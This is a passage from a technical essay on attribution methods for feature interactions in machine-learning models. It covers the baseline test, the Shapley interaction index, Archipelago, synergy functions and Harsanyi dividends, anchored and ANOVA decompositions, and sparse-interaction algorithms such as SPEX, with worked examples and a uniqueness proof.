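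Therefore, no complete attribution method can pass this test. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, for example, both fail it because they give each feature 1/2 for x₁x₂. One could keep the test and give up completeness, but in the running example, a list that stops at pairs would then contain 2, −1 and 3, and leave 6 of the 10 units unexplained. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn keep completeness and use a weaker test for methods that stop at smaller groups.

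### The case against privileging absence

The main objection is that features 1 and 2 do interact in G when feature 3 is present. At the input (1, 1, 1), removing either feature 1 or feature 2 lowers the output from 6 to 0. Someone explaining this prediction may well ask why the pair's value should depend on a case where feature 3 is missing.

Tsang and his co-authors describe an image network that recognises a cat if it detects an ear, a nose and fur. With the fur blanked out, the ear and the nose have no joint effect. But the actual photograph includes the fur, and there each matters only because the other is present, so an interaction value of zero for the two would surprise anyone looking at it.

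The zero also conflicts with a standard statistical definition of interaction, which Tsang and his co-authors use. The features in a group interact if we can't write the function as a sum of parts that each leave out one feature of the group. We can't write G as one part without x₁ plus another without x₂, so features 1 and 2 interact. Under this definition, whenever a group interacts, so does every subgroup of two or more features. The definition doesn't involve a baseline, so a value of zero from the baseline test can't mean that two features never interact.

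Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, object to the zero in almost the same example, the function cx₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zeros. They find it intuitive that features 1 and 2 interact to a degree that grows with c, and they criticise the index of Dhamdhere and colleagues for giving this pair zero at full order, as the baseline test requires. They prefer the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages a group's joint effect over all possible sets of other features, weighted equally. Its formula gives the pair c/2, or 3 for G, although the paper's example gives c.

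They state this intuition as an axiom called monotonicity. Suppose the joint effect of S is at least as large in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, and strictly larger in at least one case. Monotonicity then requires a strictly higher value for S in the first model. G and a function that is always zero meet this condition for {1, 2}, because the joint effect is 0 in both when feature 3 is absent, and 6 in G but 0 in the zero function when feature 3 is present. Monotonicity requires a higher value for {1, 2} in G, while the baseline test requires zero in both, so no method can satisfy both axioms.

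This contradiction clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Monotonicity counts the joint effect in every context, meaning every set of other features that are present. Someone who thinks the value of {1, 2} should describe only those two features has no reason to count it that way.

Patel and colleagues give a similar example, which uses the same product with the baseline (1, 1, 1) and the input (0, 0, 1). It doesn't count against the test, because feature 3 is now 1 at the baseline and so the test doesn't apply to the pair {1, 2}. Reading interactions from the polynomial's coefficients gives this pair an interaction of zero, because the product has no term in x₁x₂ alone. But for c = 6, switching either feature 1 or feature 2 to 0 lowers the output by 6, and switching both also lowers it by 6. The two single effects count the same loss twice, so the joint effect that corrects for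 this is 6. The example is a good reason not to read interactions from coefficients when the baseline isn't zero.

### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index also averages over contexts. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the formula as

I_S = Σ w(T) · δ_S(T), where w(T) = t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!

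The sum runs over all groups T of features outside S, and s and t are the numbers of features in S and T. The joint effect of S when the features in T are present is δ_S(T). For a pair {i, j}, it is

δ_S(T) = F(x_{T∪{i,j}}) − F(x_{T∪{i}}) − F(x_{T∪{j}}) + F(x_T)

The weights come from treating S as a single feature and averaging over all orders in which the features can switch on, as the Shapley value does. The pair {1, 2} in G has only two contexts, with feature 3 absent or present, and each has weight 1/2. The joint effects are 0 and 6, so the pair gets 3.

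For pairs, the index is also the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. If feature 2 is always present, G becomes 6x₁x₃ and feature 1 gets 3. If feature 2 is always absent, feature 1 gets 0, so the difference is again 3.

Because the index isn't complete, the three pairs in G add up to 9 instead of 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess depends on how many features interact. For a product of n features that raises the output by 1, the pairs' values add up to n/2, so ten features give a total of 5.

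Subtracting half of each pair's value from each of its two features restores the correct total, but it can give a feature's value the wrong sign. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 12x₁x₂x₃, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, each feature has a Shapley value of 5 and each pair gets 6. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so the correction leaves it with 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, even though it raises the output by 1 when it is the only feature present.

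Effects from different contexts can also cancel, as they did for x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃ in the previous section. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a majority vote, which for three features returns 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. If feature 3 is absent, features 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 1, because they form a majority only together. If feature 3 is present, either of them is enough for a majority, and the joint effect is −1. The index averages these effects to 0 for every pair, even though any two features together form a majority.

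The baseline context gives each pair 1, which is easier to interpret. But both approaches give the trio −2, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call non-intuitive. At full order, the −2 reduces the total of the three pairs from 3 to 1. These corrections grow quickly with the number of features. In a majority vote with eleven features, the joint effect of all eleven is −252, although the output only rises from 0 to 1. Measuring interactions from the baseline therefore avoids the cancellation between contexts, but the values can still be hard to interpret.

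### Archipelago

Tsang and colleagues extended the sensitivity axioms for Archipelago, a method that uses different contexts to find interactions and to score them. Its detector measures the joint effect of each pair with all other features present and again with all of them absent, then averages the squares of the two results. For {1, 2} in G, the joint effects are 6 and 0, so the pair gets a strength of 18. The other two pairs also get 18.

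The method then merges overlapping pairs, which turns the three pairs into the single group {1, 2, 3}. To score a group, it uses only the context in which all other features are absent:

φ(S) = F(x_S) − F(x')

The trio therefore gets 6, and the report doesn't list the pairs separately. Archipelago detects that features 1 and 2 interact when feature 3 is present, but it assigns the effect to all three. Its score also passes the baseline test, because F(x_S) equals F(x') whenever F is constant in the features of S.

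However, the score measures the total effect of a group, including the separate effects of its members. Suppose "bad" or "awful" alone lowers a sentiment score by 3, and the two together lower it by 4. The joint effect is +2, because the second word lowers the score by only 1 more, not 3. Archipelago gives the pair −4. Tsang and colleagues prefer this because people expect two negative words to get a negative score. That is a good reason to report the total effect of a phrase, but the positive joint effect also correctly describes how the two words combine.

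Measuring the score with other features absent is meant to isolate the group's contribution. In the phrase "not very bad", the word "not" changes the effect of "very bad". Replacing "not" with a blank removes this influence and shows what "very bad" contributes by itself. This argument also supports the baseline test, provided the blank is neutral.

Merging can remove a lot of detail. In the full running example, the detector gives {1, 2} a strength of 45 and the other two pairs 18 each. If it keeps all three pairs, they merge into one group with a score of 10, and we learn only the total change. Tsang and colleagues suggest that a threshold may be necessary to keep the groups small. If the threshold keeps only {1, 2}, that pair gets 4 and feature 3 gets 0, so the scores fall 6 short of the total change. The completeness of Archipelago's scores depends on merging every interaction, including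 the weaker ones.

Two experiments test whether the context matters for detection. In Tsang and colleagues' artificial functions with 40 features, some interactions appear only when 18 other features are all present, and others only when they are all absent. Archipelago separated the interacting pairs from the rest perfectly, while the Shapley interaction index did no better than chance on most of these functions. But the functions contain interactions in exactly the contexts that Archipelago checks. If calculated exactly, the index would also separate the pairs perfectly, giving every interacting pair an absolute value of at least 2/19 and every other pair zero. Its poor result probably comes from estimating its average over contexts with too few samples.

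The other experiment used BERT, a language model, on movie reviews, and ResNet152, an image classifier, on photographs. The researchers ranked pairs by their joint effect with all other features present, then averaged in their joint effect with all others absent. This changed the list of strongest pairs considerably. Adding random contexts after that changed it much less, partly because each new context has less weight in the average. The experiment suggests that trained networks, like G, have interactions that can be missed by testing only one context.

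The evidence favours scoring a group of features with the other features absent. Tsang and colleagues compared their score, which does this, with one that removes the group from the full input and records how much the output falls. They tested both on phrases in movie reviews, using the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The correlation with human sentiment labels was 0.84 with the other words absent and 0.64 with them present. However, the labels rate the sentiment of the phrase itself, which is close to what the score with other words absent measures. The result supports using that score to find out what a phrase does alone, but it doesn't show whether the words within the phrase interact.

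### Crediting the larger group

A defender of the baseline test can reply that the interaction in G isn't lost, because the trio {1, 2, 3} gets the whole 6. From this and the zeros for the pairs, we can infer that features 1 and 2 have a joint effect only when feature 3 is present. Giving the pair {1, 2} a share as well would make it harder to distinguish an interaction that needs feature 3 from one that doesn't.

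The full list also lets us calculate a group's joint effect in other contexts. We start with the group's own value and add the value of every larger group formed by adding features present in that context. In the full running example, {1, 2} has the value 3 and {1, 2, 3} has the value 6, so the joint effect of {1, 2} with feature 3 present is 9. Averaging 3 and 9 gives 6, the pair's value under the Shapley interaction index. So if we have all the values, the choice between the two approaches only changes which number we call the interaction of {1, 2}, not what we know about F at the points x_S.

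The reply works only if the report lists every group. If it covers only pairs, it omits the trio's value of 6, and the reader sees zeros for three features that work together. This matters most for models with many inputs. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the value of a pair describes what two pixels do in an otherwise blank picture, and they may well do nothing. The important effects could then belong to groups of hundreds of pixels, and there are too many such groups to list.

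It also assumes that the interaction of a group of features means the group's effect without other features. The three meanings of interaction that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn distinguish all describe only effects within the group. The Shapley interaction index also counts part of the effects of larger groups, so it fits none of these meanings. Their definitions therefore exclude the critic's preferred meaning before the baseline test is applied.

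Completeness doesn't justify this choice. A method could split every three-way interaction equally among its three pairs, giving each pair in G a value of 2 and the trio 0. Applied to all functions of three features, this rule can satisfy completeness, the null feature axiom and even full linearity, but the baseline test alone excludes it.

We could also start from the input and remove features instead of starting from the baseline and adding them. Removing any one feature from G reduces the output by all 6 units, and removing a second changes nothing further. Each single feature then gets 6, each pair gets −6 to correct for counting the same loss twice, and the trio gets 6. These values add up to 18 − 18 + 6 = 6, so they are complete too. They measure what the output loses as features are removed, while values computed from the baseline measure what it gains as features are added. The arithmetic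 doesn't determine which of the two we should measure.

Finally, crediting the trio makes sense only if feature 3 is absent at its baseline value. In the fire example, someone who says that fuel and a spark interact probably assumes that oxygen is present. They can choose a baseline that includes oxygen, and the pair then gets the whole effect. But the same baseline applies to every group, so the test still gives zero to fuel and oxygen, because the baseline has no spark. Someone who wants to credit every pair for what it does when the third feature is present has to reject the test, because no change of baseline will achieve this.

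## What the four axioms determine together

Each of the four axioms leaves many methods open, but together they leave only one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that exactly one full-order method satisfies completeness, the null feature axiom, restricted linearity and the baseline test for every function, input and baseline. They call it the synergy function. It gives a group S the value

φ_S = Σ (−1)^(s − t) · F(x_T)

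The sum runs over all groups T within S, including S itself and the empty group, and s and t are the numbers of features in S and T. The output for S has a plus sign, and the sign flips with each feature removed. This alternating sum is the Möbius transform. For a single feature it is F(x_{i}) − F(x'), and for a pair it is the joint effect when all other features are absent.

Here are the synergies for the running example at the input (1, 1, 1):

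| Group | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| {2} | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| {3} | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| {1, 2} | 8 − 6 − 3 + 4 = 3 | 14 − 6 − 3 + 4 = 9 |
| {1, 3} | 6 − 6 − 4 + 4 = 0 | 6 − 6 − 4 + 4 = 0 |
| {2, 3} | 3 − 3 − 4 + 4 = 0 | 3 − 3 − 4 + 4 = 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 14 − 8 − 6 − 3 + 6 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 6 | 14 − 14 − 6 − 3 + 6 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 0 |

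Both columns add up to 10. In the right-hand column, every group that contains feature 3 gets zero, because the outputs with and without that feature are equal and cancel in pairs.

### The proof

Let F_S be the function F with all features outside S frozen at their baseline values, so that F_S(x) = F(x_S). In the running example, with the baseline (0, 0, 0), the frozen function for the pair {1, 2} is 4 + 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₁²x₂. Let I be any full-order method that satisfies the four axioms.

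1. The difference F − F_S is zero whenever the features outside S are at their baseline values. By the baseline test, the method gives S the value zero for this difference.
2. By restricted linearity, adding the difference to F_S doesn't change the value of S. The sum is F, so I_S(F) = I_S(F_S).
3. Suppose S is a single feature i. Then F_S depends on no other feature, and by the null feature axiom every group except {i} gets zero for F_S. By completeness, {i} gets the whole change, F(x_{i}) − F(x').
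4. Now suppose we already know that the axioms fix the values of all groups with up to k features, for every function. Let S have k + 1 features. By the null feature axiom, only groups within S can have non-zero values for F_S. By completeness, their values add up to F(x_S) − F(x').
5. All of these groups except S have at most k features, so the axioms already fix their values. The value of S is whatever remains of F(x_S) − F(x') after we subtract them.

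Steps 4 and 5 take us from single features to pairs, then to trios, and so on up to the full group. For the trio in the running example, the change is 10 and the smaller groups account for 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 6. Writing out the subtractions in full gives the alternating sum.

This shows that only the synergy function can satisfy the axioms. We still have to check that it does. If we add up the synergies of all groups, including the empty one, every output except F(x) appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so only F(x) remains. Subtracting the empty group's synergy, F(x'), gives completeness. If S contains a null feature, the outputs with and without that feature are equal and have opposite signs, so the synergy is zero. If F stays constant while only the features in S vary, all the outputs in the sum are equal and half of them have a minus sign, so the synergy is again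 zero. Restricted linearity holds because the sum is linear in F.

The proof uses the method's values for F_S and F − F_S as well as for the model we want to explain. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the method accepts every real-valued function, including these two. The argument would fail for a method that accepts only functions with outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, because F − F_S can be negative.

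### The empty group

The baseline test needs an exception for the empty group. If S is empty, x_S is always the baseline, so F(x_S) is constant for every F. Without the exception, the test would require a value of zero, but the alternating sum gives F(x'), which is 4 in the running example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn don't mention the exception when they state the test, but this doesn't affect their proof because it begins with non-empty groups.

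With the exception in place, the axioms hardly restrict the empty group's value. Completeness leaves it out of the total, and the null feature axiom doesn't apply to a group without features. A method could give the empty group F(x'), zero or twice F(x') and still satisfy all four axioms. F(x') is a convenient convention because the values of all groups then add up to the output itself. The theorem determines only the values of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups.

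### Linearity and symmetry

Full linearity follows from the theorem, since the alternating sum only adds and subtracts outputs:

φ_S(aF + bG) = a · φ_S(F) + b · φ_S(G)

The synergy function also treats all features alike, so relabelling the features only relabels the values. This property is the symmetry axiom in game theory. The usual uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value depends on it because an attribution method has to split joint effects between features. A full-order method that passes the baseline test does not split joint effects, so it does not need this axiom to be unique.

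Dhamdhere and colleagues had already proved a uniqueness theorem for interaction methods that gives the same values at full order. They assume full linearity, symmetry, completeness, the additive dummy axiom and a condition on how joint effects may pass to smaller groups. At full order their symmetry axiom is redundant, for the reason just given. They also treat each feature as either present or absent, whereas Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorem covers features with continuous values and assumes a weaker form of linearity.

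### Pure interactions

The synergy of a group has a value for each input, so it is a function of the input. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the synergy of {1, 2} in the running example is 3x₁²x₂, and that of {1, 2, 3} is 6x₁x₂x₃. Each is a pure interaction, meaning that it depends on exactly the features in its group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. For a polynomial and a baseline of zeros, the synergy of a group is the sum of all terms that contain exactly its features.

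The method also works for functions that aren't polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example a + bx₁² + c·sin(x₂) + dx₁x₂², again with a baseline of zeros. Its synergies are a for the empty group, bx₁² for feature 1, c·sin(x₂) for feature 2 and dx₁x₂² for the pair. The method doesn't need gradients. For the minimum of x₁ and x₂, with the same baseline and the input (1, 3), the single features have synergies of zero and the pair has a synergy of 1. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients gave different attributions for this function because they split the pair's synergy differently.

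Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that every function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of pure interactions of different feature groups, and that these parts are the synergies. If all features outside a group S are held at the baseline, every part that involves one of them becomes zero, so F(x_S) is the sum of the parts for groups within S. When S is a single feature, its part is therefore F(x_S) minus the constant. When S is a pair, its part is what remains after subtracting the constant and the two single-feature parts. The parts for larger groups follow in the same way.

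The requirement that each part be zero at the baseline is what makes the sum unique. Without it, we could also write

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1

and say that the function contains two separate effects as well as an interaction. These are in fact the pure interactions for the baseline (1, 1).

We can therefore derive the synergies from this definition of a pure interaction alone, without the four axioms. This is a useful check on the theorem, but it doesn't independently support the baseline test. A critic who thinks that features 1 and 2 interact in 6x₁x₂x₃ will also reject the definition, because it classifies the whole function as an interaction of three features.

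A group's synergy can be zero at one input without being zero everywhere. With the baseline (0, 0, 1), the trio's synergy in the running example is 6x₁x₂(x₃ − 1). It's zero at our input only because x₃ is 1 there. At (1, 1, 2), it is 6.

### Whether all four axioms are necessary

The theorem doesn't show whether all four axioms are needed. For a single feature they aren't, since completeness alone gives that feature the whole change. For two features, we can show that all four are needed by finding, for each axiom, a different method that satisfies the other three. This check is not from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper. We write s₁, s₂ and s₁₂ for the synergies of {1}, {2} and {1, 2}.

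| Axiom dropped | Value of {1} | Value of {2} | Value of {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline test | s₁ + s₁₂/4 | s₂ + s₁₂/4 | s₁₂/2 |
| Null feature | 0 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂ |
| Completeness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted linearity | s₁(1 + s₁₂) | s₂ | s₁₂(1 − s₁) |

Recursive Shapley, in the top row, applies the Shapley value repeatedly. It satisfies completeness and full linearity. If feature 1 is null, s₁ and s₁₂ are zero, so {1} and {1, 2} get zero, as the null feature axiom requires. But for x₁x₂, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, Recursive Shapley gives each single feature 1/4, although changing either feature alone doesn't change the output.

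Without the null feature axiom, a method can assign the whole effect to the full group of features, which is the pair when there are two. This method is complete and linear, and it passes the baseline test because the pair gets a non-zero value only when F changes. But for the function x₁, the pair gets the whole effect even though feature 2 is null. Without completeness, a method can assign zero to every group, which trivially satisfies the other three axioms.

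In the last row, the terms s₁s₁₂ cancel when we add up the values, so the method is complete. If either feature is null, s₁₂ is zero and the values are the ordinary synergies. If F stays constant when only feature 1 varies, s₁ is zero and so is the value of {1}. The same reasoning covers {2} and the pair. Restricted linearity fails, for example, when F = x₁ and G = x₁x₂, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. The method gives {1} the value 1 for F and 0 for G, but 2 for F + G, even though G is a zero-interaction function for {1}.

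Anyone who dislikes the synergies can therefore avoid them by giving up any one of the four axioms, but the alternatives are not equally appealing. Few people would want a method that reports nothing or one that gives everything to the full group. Most of the serious alternatives, including the Shapley interaction index and Recursive Shapley, fail the baseline test, so that axiom least fits Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's description of their assumptions as "modest".

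### Harsanyi dividends

In 1963, the economist John Harsanyi used the same alternating sum for cooperative games, where F(x_T) is what a coalition T of players can earn. The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition is what it earns beyond the dividends of all smaller coalitions within it. Harsanyi noticed that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members. In the running example, feature 1 gets its own 2, half of the pair's 3 and a third of the trio's 6, which adds up to the 5.5 calculated earlier.

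Machine learning researchers now use the dividends for more than attributions. *INTER* (2025), for example, uses them in a method for reducing hallucinations in models that process both images and text. It describes the dividend as a unique measure of interaction effects and cites the axioms of the Shapley value as support. But Recursive Shapley also satisfies those axioms (linearity, symmetry, completeness and null feature), so proving uniqueness requires a further condition, such as the baseline test.

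Lundstrom and Razaviyayn name the Harsanyi dividend as the main precursor of the synergy function. They consider the synergy function new because it turns a function of continuous features into other such functions, whereas earlier work assumed that each feature is either present or absent.

### The anchored decomposition

However, numerical analysts had long been decomposing functions of continuous variables this way. They call it the anchored decomposition, and the baseline is the anchor. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it back at least to Sobol' in 1969. The term for one variable is the function's value with only that variable moved from the anchor, minus its value at the anchor, which matches the synergy of a single feature. The decomposition is therefore older than Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper suggests, though their theorem gives a new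 reason to use it.

Numerical analysts chose an anchor for a different reason. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) explains that the decomposition is especially useful for integrals over a very large or infinite number of variables, when each evaluation can move only finitely many of them away from a default value. That default is then a natural anchor, and the mathematics works equally well whether or not it represents the absence of something.

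Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, show that the anchored decomposition belongs to a larger family. For each variable, choose an operation that removes the function's dependence on that variable. Applying the operation twice must have the same effect as applying it once, and the order of the variables must not matter. Every such choice gives a way to write the function as a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each group. Setting the variable to its baseline value gives the synergies. For two variables, if P₁ and P₂ are the operations, the term for the pair is

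F − P₁F − P₂F + P₁P₂F

and with P₁ and P₂ setting x₁ and x₂ to the baseline, this is the pair's synergy.

Kuo and colleagues also prove that all these decompositions are minimal. If F can be written as a sum in which no term depends on all the features in a group S, then the terms for S and for every larger group containing S are zero, whichever operations we choose. For example, if an image model adds a score for the left half of a picture to a score for the right half, no group with pixels from both halves has any synergy, for any baseline.

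This limits the errors a bad baseline can cause. It can make a single joint effect look like several effects of smaller groups, as in the baseline experiments described earlier, but it can't produce an interaction between features that the model never combines.

The result also narrows the dispute over the baseline test. Under the statistical definition of interaction given earlier, the features in a group interact exactly when the group, or some larger group containing it, has a synergy that is nonzero for at least one input. The full list of synergy functions therefore includes every interaction, though it may record an interaction under a larger group than the critics would like.

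### Averaging instead of freezing

The best-known member of the same family is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. It averages over a variable's distribution instead of setting the variable to a baseline value. *Worst-Case Completion of Tensors with Approximately Few ANOVA Terms* (2026) gives a recursive definition that looks just like step 5 of the proof. The term for a group is the function averaged over all variables outside the group, minus the terms for all smaller groups within it.

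Suppose each feature in the running example is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output over the eight cases is 6, so the ANOVA terms at the input (1, 1, 1) divide a difference of 8 instead of 10.

| Group | Synergy, baseline (0, 0, 0) | ANOVA term |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2.5 |
| {2} | −1 | 1 |
| {3} | 0 | 0.75 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 1.5 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0.75 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0.75 |
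| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 0.75 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

Feature 2 lowers the output when it appears alone, but raises it on average over the other features. Most of the trio's 6 has moved to the smaller groups, because the average includes cases in which some of the three features are already present.

The ANOVA terms satisfy linearity and the null feature axiom, and they are complete if we measure the change from the average output. They fail only the baseline test. For the function 6x₁x₂x₃, the pair {1, 2} gets a term of 0.75, although varying these two features doesn't change the output when feature 3 is 0.

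In exchange, ANOVA explains how the output varies over the data. The terms average to zero in each of their own variables, and as *Effective dimension* notes, they are the only terms that do. The variances of the terms therefore add up to the variance of the function. In the example, the output has a variance of 11.75. Feature 1 alone accounts for 6.25 of it (53%), and the trio for 0.56 (5%). The variances of synergies need not add up this way. However, the usual version of ANOVA requires the features to be independent, which they seldom are in real data.

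The two approaches are closely related, because averaging the synergies over baselines drawn at random from the same distribution gives the ANOVA terms. For the trio, only the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives a non-zero synergy, which is 6. That baseline has probability 1/8, so the average is 6/8 = 0.75. Averaging over baselines, as expected gradients does for Integrated Gradients, therefore answers a different question rather than answering the original one more reliably. It divides up the difference from the average output among the features, instead of the difference from the output at one chosen baseline, and it credits each feature for its effects in many contexts.

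### The cost of calculating synergies

A full list of synergies requires the output at all 2ⁿ points x_S, which is about a million evaluations for 20 features, about a billion for 30 and more than 10³⁰ for 100. The arithmetic afterwards takes comparatively little compute. For each feature in turn, we subtract the entry for every group without it from the entry for the same group with it. In the running example, the trio's entry goes from 14 to 11, then to 9 and then to 6.

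Small groups need far fewer evaluations. The synergy of a pair depends on only four outputs, however many features the model has. With 100 features, 5,051 evaluations are enough to calculate the synergies of all single features and pairs exactly. By completeness, the synergies of the larger groups must sum to the rest of the change, though positive and negative synergies can cancel.

To go beyond small groups, we need the model to have some structure. *Learning to Understand* (2024) gives an algorithm for when only K of the 2ⁿ synergies are non-zero. Under certain assumptions, it finds them with a number of evaluations proportional to Kn. If no interaction involves more than t features, the number of evaluations is proportional to Kt log n. The paper also reports that the largest synergies can be up to twice as faithful to the original function as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number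 of terms.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) say in *SPEX* that this algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. The synergy of ten features is computed by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if each output has a small independent error, the error in the synergy is typically 32 times as large. Even if a trained network's outputs are exact, its synergies are at best approximately sparse, and the small ones that the algorithm ignores act as errors.

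SPEX avoids the problem by using a Fourier transform, which averages the outputs instead of adding them up. It replaces words or other features with a mask token and measures how the output changes. It can handle about 1,000 features, whereas earlier methods for calculating interactions could handle only about 20. It still requires tens of thousands of evaluations. With 100 features, for example, it needs about 20,000 to find interactions of up to five features among 79 million candidates.

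*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of ten. It hides random sets of features, records the model's outputs, and trains small decision trees to predict those outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, which is easy, and keeps the largest.

### Whether trained networks have few large synergies

In ProxySPEX, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions. Butler and colleagues also found that important interactions are usually hierarchical. If you drop one feature from a group that has one of the largest coefficients, the smaller group also has one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

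But Fourier coefficients differ from synergies. If each feature is present half the time, the coefficients are the ANOVA terms of the previous table, apart from their signs. The function 6x₁x₂x₃ has a single synergy, but it has eight Fourier coefficients of size 0.75, one for each group including the empty one. It is perfectly hierarchical by Butler and colleagues' measure, even though no group smaller than all three features has any effect by itself. So the hierarchy they observed is compatible with a model that has large synergies only for large groups.

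Converting the coefficients into synergies gives the pair {1, 2} in the running example a synergy of 4 · (1.5 − 0.75) = 3, and the trio one of 8 · 0.75 = 6. The factor doubles with each additional feature. A coefficient for a group of five features affects the synergies of at most 32 groups, so 200 such coefficients correspond to at most 6,400 synergies, a tiny fraction of all possible groups drawn from 256 words. But the conversion multiplies any error in a coefficient by up to 32.

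Butler and colleagues also tested accuracy by hiding random sets of features, so about half of a review's words are usually missing. A 256-word review almost never keeps fewer than 80 words. But the synergy of a small group depends on the model's output when almost everything is missing. A list of coefficients can predict the output very well on half-hidden reviews and still be wrong about these cases. The success of ProxySPEX is therefore good evidence that a few terms can summarise a network's typical behaviour under masking, but only weak evidence about its synergies.

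Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, come closer to measuring synergies directly. They tested image classifiers, a network for three-dimensional shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each input, they selected nine or ten features, such as words or image patches, and evaluated the network on every combination of them. They then described the outputs using AND terms, which like synergies have an effect only if all their features are present, and OR terms, which have an effect if at least one is present.

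With ten features there are 2,048 possible terms. On average, between 10 and 79 of them were large, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would mean an exact match). Larger models didn't have noticeably more large terms than smaller models.

The OR terms make this result hard to translate into synergies, though. Suppose any one of three words raises the output by 1 and further words add nothing. One OR term describes this effect, but describing it with synergies takes seven numbers: 1 for each word, −1 for each pair and 1 for the trio. An OR term for ten features corresponds to 1,023 synergies. With ten features, there are also 2,048 terms to describe only 1,024 outputs, so many different lists of terms fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues choose a list with few large terms, and the synergies alone may be much less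 sparse.

Some evidence suggests that the terms do more than summarize one input. In a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 frequent terms covered 83% of the large terms found in individual photographs. For three-dimensional models of motorbikes, a similar list covered 69%. Zhang and colleagues also compared networks with copies trained on the test data. More than 70% of the effect of single features appeared in both, but only 33% of the effect of groups of six. The terms for large groups therefore seem to be less reliable descriptions of what a network has learned.

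There are also theoretical reasons to expect sparsity. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reviews conditions under which earlier work proved that AND interactions, which are synergies, are sparse. These include that groups above a certain size have no synergy, and that the network's average confidence doesn't fall as more features become visible. The size condition already assumes much of the conclusion, since with ten features and a limit of three per group, only 175 of the 1,023 non-empty groups could have a synergy.

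Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the average output rises steadily and smoothly as features become visible. But positive and negative interactions can cancel in an average, so their bound on the number of large terms depends on how much cancellation there is. They measured cancellation in networks rather than deriving it, and found that it was low enough to meet their threshold for 97% of inputs to language models and 87% of inputs to image classifiers.

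There is reasonable evidence that a short list can describe a network on inputs with around ten features, if the list can include OR terms. For whole documents and images, the evidence concerns Fourier coefficients, and no one can check the synergies by calculating them all.

Even a short list may be hard to understand. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers find complex logical interactions between words or phrases difficult to interpret. It discusses a test of SPEX that measured how much the interactions overlapped with the facts people had marked as supporting an answer. Because the annotations were a flat set of words, they could show whether SPEX had found the relevant words, but not whether it had correctly described how those words work together.

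## Explanations limited to small groups of features

A full list of synergies is usually too long to calculate or read, so most methods in use score only single features, or single features and pairs. In the running example, a list that stops at pairs has no entry for the trio {1, 2, 3}, whose synergy is 6. Completeness still requires the entries to add up to 10, so the method has to divide those 6 units among smaller groups. Methods differ mainly in how they do this.

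### The weaker baseline test

Below full order, a complete method can't pass the baseline test in its original form. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore use a weaker test for methods of order k. If a function is a pure interaction of a group with at most k features, the method must give zero to every proper subgroup, meaning every smaller group within it. Larger pure interactions are exempt, because the method has no entry for the groups they belong to. (In one place the paper paraphrases the condition as "at least size k", but its formal statement and proofs use "at most".)

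At order 2, the test requires zero for {1} and {2} when the function is x₁x₂. It requires nothing when the function is 6x₁x₂x₃. Together with completeness, linearity and the null feature axiom, it settles how to credit every synergy of up to k features:

1. Take a pure interaction of a group S with at most k features. All features outside S are null, so only groups within S can get a non-zero value.
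2. The weaker test gives zero to the proper subgroups of S.
3. By completeness, S gets the whole change.
4. By linearity, the same holds for each such synergy when it is part of a larger function.

Two methods that satisfy all four conditions can therefore differ only in how they handle synergies of more than k features. In the running example at order 2, they can differ only in how they handle the trio's 6 units. At full order there are no larger synergies, and the same steps give the synergy function.

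Step 4 requires full linearity. The restricted axiom is enough at full order because each group gets only its own synergy. Below full order, a pair can get non-zero shares of many larger synergies, and restricted linearity doesn't specify how to add them up.

At order 1, the weaker test places no constraint on attribution methods, because a single feature contains no smaller group except the empty one. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both pass it, but so does the crude rule that divides the change equally among all features the function depends on.

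### Interaction distribution

Dhamdhere and colleagues use a stronger axiom called interaction distribution. For a pure interaction of any size, every proper subgroup with fewer than k features must get zero. This implies the weaker test, because a proper subgroup of a group with at most k features has fewer than k.

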